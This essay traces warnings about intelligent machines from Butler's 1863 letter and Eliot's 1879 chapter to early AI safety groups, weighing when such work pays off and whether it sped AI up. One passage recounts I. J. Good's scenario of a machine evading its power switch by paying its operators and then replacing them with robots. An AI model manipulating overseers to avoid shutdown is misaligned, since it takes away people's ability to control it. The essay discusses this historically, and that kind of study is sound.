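In 1998 a power company could test for the Y2K fault by setting a clock forward, but when Samuel Butler warned about intelligent machines in June 1863, his readers had nothing to test. Butler was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he suggested that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants. He wrote that people were "creating our own successors" by improving machines every day, and would eventually be to machines what dogs and horses are to people.

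Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed, repair and build them until they could reproduce by themselves. He still called for people to destroy every machine at once, and wrote that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

### Butler's joke and Eliot's parody

Nine years later Butler told Charles Darwin that he had developed this "obviously absurd" theory "for mere fun". In the letter (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), he said he wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible. But he had a reason to play the idea down, because he had just used it in his novel *Erewhon* and was writing to apologise after some critics thought he was mocking Darwin. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, describes how he kept returning to the subject and changing his mind. In 1865 he treated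 machines as extra limbs that improve their owners, and in *Erewhon* as something closer to parasites. He probably found the question interesting without believing his first answer.

George Eliot took up the same fear in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, published in 1879. Her narrator, Theophrastus, has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He imagines later machines that reason, repair themselves and reproduce, while people lose their work, then their strength and finally their place on Earth. His friend Trost replies that machines depend on people and will free them for higher thought. At the end Theophrastus says of his own premises, "Nobody really holds them."

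In *Artificial Intelligence*, the literary scholar Helen Small (2020) reads the chapter as a parody of both men. She thinks Eliot foresaw how people would argue about AI more than AI itself. Theophrastus jumps from a machine that weighs coins to machines that find true premises. His conclusion looks much more plausible now than it did in 1879, but a coin scale is still poor evidence for it.

### A year spent on thinking machines

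A reformer who set aside a year to act on Butler's letter in 1863 would have had little practical work to do. The only remedy Butler offered was to destroy all machinery, and there were no computers to make safe or AI companies to regulate. At the time, the Factory Acts covered few industries outside textiles, and Parliament was about to extend them to others, including the potteries and match factories that employed many children. A year spent campaigning for that extension might have brought factory inspection to those children sooner.

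At least one talented Victorian did spend time on thinking machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes an imaginary machine that Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, designed around 1867. Its brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, so the machine would learn to associate one event with another. Marshall thought such machines might build others like themselves and evolve by natural selection. He presented the design to a discussion club in Cambridge, but nobody published it until 1994, by which time computers had been learning associations for decades.

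The reformer should therefore have spent the year on factory children, even if everything Butler predicted eventually comes true. Nobody in 1863 could have done much to change the outcome, and Garfinkel makes the same point about the Industrial Revolution as a whole. The children also certainly needed help, and the reformer could check whether the work was helping.

Writing a letter takes little time, so a warning can be worthwhile long before the problem justifies a career. Butler may have spent a few evenings on his letter, and *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that Alan Turing referred to Butler's work in 1951 when discussing machines that might surpass people.

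(Eliot's readers could already have met a version of the distraction argument. In *Middlemarch*, as Small points out, two friends argue about whether electoral reform is a distraction from practical measures against poverty and disease.)

### The 2025 exchange about Eliot

In 2025 a post called *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprinted Eliot's chapter on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers write, and praised how well it had anticipated modern fears. A sceptic whom another commenter calls Matthew saw this as awkward for people who hold those fears. If someone could make the core argument in the 19th century, he wrote, then the technical details of today's AI can't be what convinces people that catastrophe is likely. He suspected that a general distrust of artificial minds was mainly what persuaded them.

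One commenter replied that Leonardo da Vinci also believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and nobody thinks this made the Wright brothers' technical knowledge irrelevant. The hypothesis that something smarter than people might displace them is old, and evidence from modern AI can make it more or less probable.

Matthew replied that he was talking only about people who think catastrophe is more likely than not. He accepted that modern AI was the main reason for someone's belief if their estimate had risen from 5% before modern AI to 95% afterwards, but said it was not if their estimate had been 95% all along.

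Raising an estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 95% requires extraordinary evidence. The odds go from 19 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour, so the evidence must be 361 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Raising the estimate to only 50% requires evidence that is 19 times as likely. Anyone who reports either change should be able to name the evidence for it.

Another commenter suggested that much of it concerns timing. Suppose someone has long believed, from abstract reasoning, that highly capable AI would have an 80% chance of ending in disaster if it arrived within ten years. When she thought it had a 10% chance of arriving that soon, her estimate of the risk of such a disaster was 8%. If rapid progress raises the 10% to 75%, her estimate rises to 60%, although she has learned nothing new about whether such an AI would be dangerous.

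This explains how new evidence can matter a lot to someone with a long-held fear. Matthew is still partly right, because the 80% rests on reasoning that didn't need modern AI. That reasoning could be sound, but benchmark scores can't show that it is.

### Warnings that nobody reprints

People repost Eliot's chapter because it looks prescient, while the many Victorian predictions that didn't come true are ignored. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), lukeprog compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, starting with Butler and ending in 1993. It shows how the ideas developed but not how reliable such warnings are, because it doesn't set out to count the false ones.

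Suppose 200 Victorians each warned of a different distant danger, and five were right. An anthology of those five would make Victorian foresight look perfect, but a warning picked at random from the 200 in 1879 would have had only a 1 in 40 chance of being right.

Even the prescient texts contain predictions that have not come true. Butler imagined machines would one day breed, but Taylor and Dorin acknowledge that nobody has yet built the large self-reproducing machines he and his successors described. Eliot's narrator also expects people to become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" as machines take over their work.

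Fears of that kind later did damage. *80,000 Hours, If It Were Founded In Interwar Britain* imagines the careers charity a century ago, based on a history of what far-sighted British people worried about in the 1920s and 1930s. The imagined charity's top priority is preventing another war, and it wants stable countries to take in everyone who wishes to leave Nazi Germany. But its second priority is eugenics, including the sterilisation of people on welfare, and its third is a planned economy, for which it cites the "extraordinary success" of the Soviet Five-Year Plans.

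A thoughtful reader at the time would have struggled to tell the good advice from the bad, since all of it sounded humane and scientific. Eugenics and economic planning were also programmes of social reform, so social reformers have as much reason as AI safety advocates to remember their own movement's mistakes.

Old warnings seem to have offered little practical help either. When a commenter doubted that the timeline was worth the effort, lukeprog replied that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere, but he hadn't found one.

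### When early work is worth most

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), explains why most research on a distant danger should wait. People see the far future poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one way of making AI safe may find that the danger came from something else, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

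He named four kinds of work that gain from an early start:

- **Course setting.** A movement that is heading the wrong way loses less if it turns early.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who trains early has longer to use the skill.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that people must complete in order, however many of them there are. Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

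In a survey Ord cited, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With decades apparently left, he recommended working on direction, skills and growth first and leaving most of the specific research until later. He allowed for some early research, since a field needs results to attract academics and donors.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) emphasises that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is a reason to start sooner. Work planned for 2035 is useless if the danger comes in 2030. If early research is worth a tenth as much as later research, starting early is better only if there is more than a 90% chance that the danger arrives before the later research is done. If early research is worth half as much, the chance has to be more than 50%.

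AI has advanced quickly since 2014, so an early start looks wiser now than it did then. But Ord had only the forecasts available at the time, and it was reasonable to base a plan on the median expert's view.

### Szilard and the bomb

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group worried about advanced AI, published two studies by Katja Grace on earlier attempts to prevent technological disasters. One was about Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised years in advance that a nuclear chain reaction could produce a bomb. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's findings.

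Szilard's forecasts were excellent. He predicted a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and later predicted that it could be critical in the conflict with Germany. His actions were much less successful. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934 and had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret by 1936. Grace couldn't tell whether he meant to hide the technology or to interest the military in it, but the patent achieved neither.

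Szilard had more success in persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a paper that led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany's project on balance, but the project ended up far behind the American one for other reasons.

In 1939 Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the bomb. Physics World gives the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace found that the letter led to a government committee, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the American programme's later acceleration.

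If Grace is right, Szilard foresaw the danger about as well as anyone could and still had little effect on it. He might also have made things worse. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, so the Americans were racing a rival that had dropped out. Szilard couldn't have known this in 1939, so it would be unfair to blame him. But anyone who warns of a powerful technology has to consider that some listeners will want to build it first.

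### The Asilomar conference

Grace's other case began in 1972, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from a common gut bacterium. Another scientist worried about what would happen if Berg put the combined DNA into the bacterium, and Berg stopped the experiment. Two years later, a committee under Berg asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments of this type, and they all did. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules.

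Grace (2015) concludes in *The Asilomar Conference* that the dangers scientists feared in 1975 were close to non-existent. Their pause in research may still have been reasonable, because even a small chance of a terrible epidemic can justify caution. Scientists disagree about whether their colleagues should have known at the time that the dangers were so small. The pause lasted about seven months and delayed promising research. The rules that followed improved laboratory safety in general, which was useful because many scientists new to the field handled microbes carelessly.

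The conference is a weaker precedent for AI safety than it first appears. The biologists were addressing experiments they could already do, and Grace found no sign that they prepared for dangers fifteen or more years away. Leading figures in the field also organised the effort, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk.

Grace also explains why ordinary precautions may fail against an extreme danger. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, there will be half as many of them, but if it destroys civilisation, the procedures will only delay that by about a month.

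Asilomar may also have caused some distraction. The organisers deliberately left out military uses and social questions such as the genetic engineering of people. One of them, David Baltimore, told Grace that worry about engineered weapons had probably reduced concern about natural germs, which he thought were still the more promising weapons. This is one scientist's impression of one danger crowding out attention to another in the same field.

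### AI safety before 2015

From about 2000 to 2015, only a few small groups worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI. The most prominent were MIRI and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

The groups' descriptions of problems have held up best, and some of these descriptions are older than the groups. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a power switch might not protect people from an extremely intelligent machine. According to lukeprog's timeline, he imagined the machine recommending its own operators, paying them well and later replacing them with robots. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. They hadn't, but safety researchers took up the question, and by 2016 Google was proposing its red button.

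The groups also helped build a field. In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar to discuss beneficial AI. Bostrom's group, the Future of Humanity Institute, reported that he spoke there about how the problem of controlling AI affects strategies for governing it, and that his colleague Owain Evans presented work on safety. The field has grown quickly since then.

Much of the mathematics has been less useful so far. It dealt with idealised agents that maximise a "utility function", a formula that gives every outcome a score. In the 2025 exchange about Eliot, one commenter searched Arbital, a website that set out many of the early arguments, and found five pages of results for "utility function" but only two results for "deep learning". Today's leading models come from deep learning, and nobody writes their goals down as a formula. MIRI has since moved most of its effort from mathematics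 to policy and public warnings. Another commenter defended the older work as a general theory of how goal-directed systems behave. That work may still prove useful, but so far it looks like the nearsighted research Ord described.

The effort was cheap. If an average of 20 people worked on it for 15 years, at $100,000 a year each, it cost $30 million. If donors could instead have saved a life for every $5,000 they gave to a malaria charity, the same money would have saved 6,000 lives. To save as many lives in expectation, the work had to lower the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by about 1 in 1.3 million. Nobody can show that it did, but it was a reasonable bet for a donor who thought the danger plausible and cared about the expected number of lives saved. It probably took almost nothing away from labour reform, because few of these donors or researchers would otherwise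 have funded or worked on that.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

This calculation leaves out what may be the largest cost. In August 2026 the blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, argued that people who feared AI had helped to build it:

- Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped to invent a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It turned programs that merely continued a text into useful assistants.
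- A small group of effective altruists worked out early that language models improve predictably with size. This made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.
- Amodei urged OpenAI to use an entire new supercomputer, with 10,000 chips, for a single language model, although many colleagues were sceptical. He then left to co-found Anthropic, which also builds leading models.

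Elon Musk, an early donor to safety research, also co-founded OpenAI. Together, these cases are strong evidence that some of the people most worried about AI helped to advance it.

It is much harder to say how much sooner AI arrived as a result. henryaj admits that this might have happened anyway. Larger models improve predictably whoever builds them, so other researchers would probably have noticed this, perhaps a few years later. The training method also had a safety purpose, because it teaches models to follow instructions. Any technique that makes AI do what people want is likely to make it easier to sell.

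The charge also doesn't apply to everyone who warned early. MIRI didn't build large language models, and many early donors only paid for research. One could also defend those who joined the companies by arguing that worried people in charge are better than careless ones. henryaj writes that the leaders of nearly all the top laboratories now call for slowing or pausing development, but considers a recent proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind far too weak.

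henryaj suggests that the effective altruists should have kept quiet for longer, as Szilard first did. Grace's study makes this less attractive than it sounds, since Szilard's secrecy largely ended when one physicist refused to cooperate. There were far more AI researchers in 2015 than nuclear physicists in 1939, and most of them saw no reason for secrecy.

Ord's advice looks riskier in this light. He recommended building up money, influence and supporters because people could use them for whatever turned out to matter, but that also meant people could use them to build AI. A company training language models wanted to hire talented young engineers who had come to believe that AI would transform the world, and had little use for specialists in the mathematics of idealised agents.

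The early worriers' net effect could be good or bad, and nobody knows the numbers needed to tell which. Suppose they brought advanced AI forward by three years, and each lost year of preparation raised the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, or 1.5 points in all. They then did more good than harm only if the field they built lowers the risk by more than 1.5 points.

If henryaj is right, workers lost those three years as well. Translators and junior programmers would have had more time to retrain, and unions more time to win laws on dismissal by software. Early safety advocates may therefore have harmed workers far more by hastening automation than by drawing attention away from labour, although patients and others who benefit from AI would have gained sooner.

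### Half an outcome

henryaj's essay starts from an admission by the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews. At a conference in 2015, Matthews heard effective altruists warn about superintelligent AI and didn't take them seriously, partly because the idea was weird. He now says he was wrong.

The idea's weirdness was a poor reason to dismiss it, but events since 2015 have confirmed only part of it. AI has become far more capable than most people expected. As of 2026, it is still unclear whether AI will escape human control, so the progress that embarrassed Matthews doesn't show that the warnings about catastrophe were right.

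Outcome bias could distort later judgments of the early warnings in either direction. If AI causes a catastrophe, any survivors may say that the early researchers foresaw it and that everyone should have funded them, even if their mathematics would never have helped. Survivors may also blame those researchers for founding the AI companies. If AI stays under control, people may remember the warnings as hysteria, while safety advocates take credit for averting a danger that might never have existed.

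People on both sides can still record their judgments before the outcome is known. A safety advocate could write down today which research she expects to have helped by 2035 and what would convince her that it hadn't. A critic could write down how likely he thinks a catastrophe is and which precautions he would pay for at that probability.
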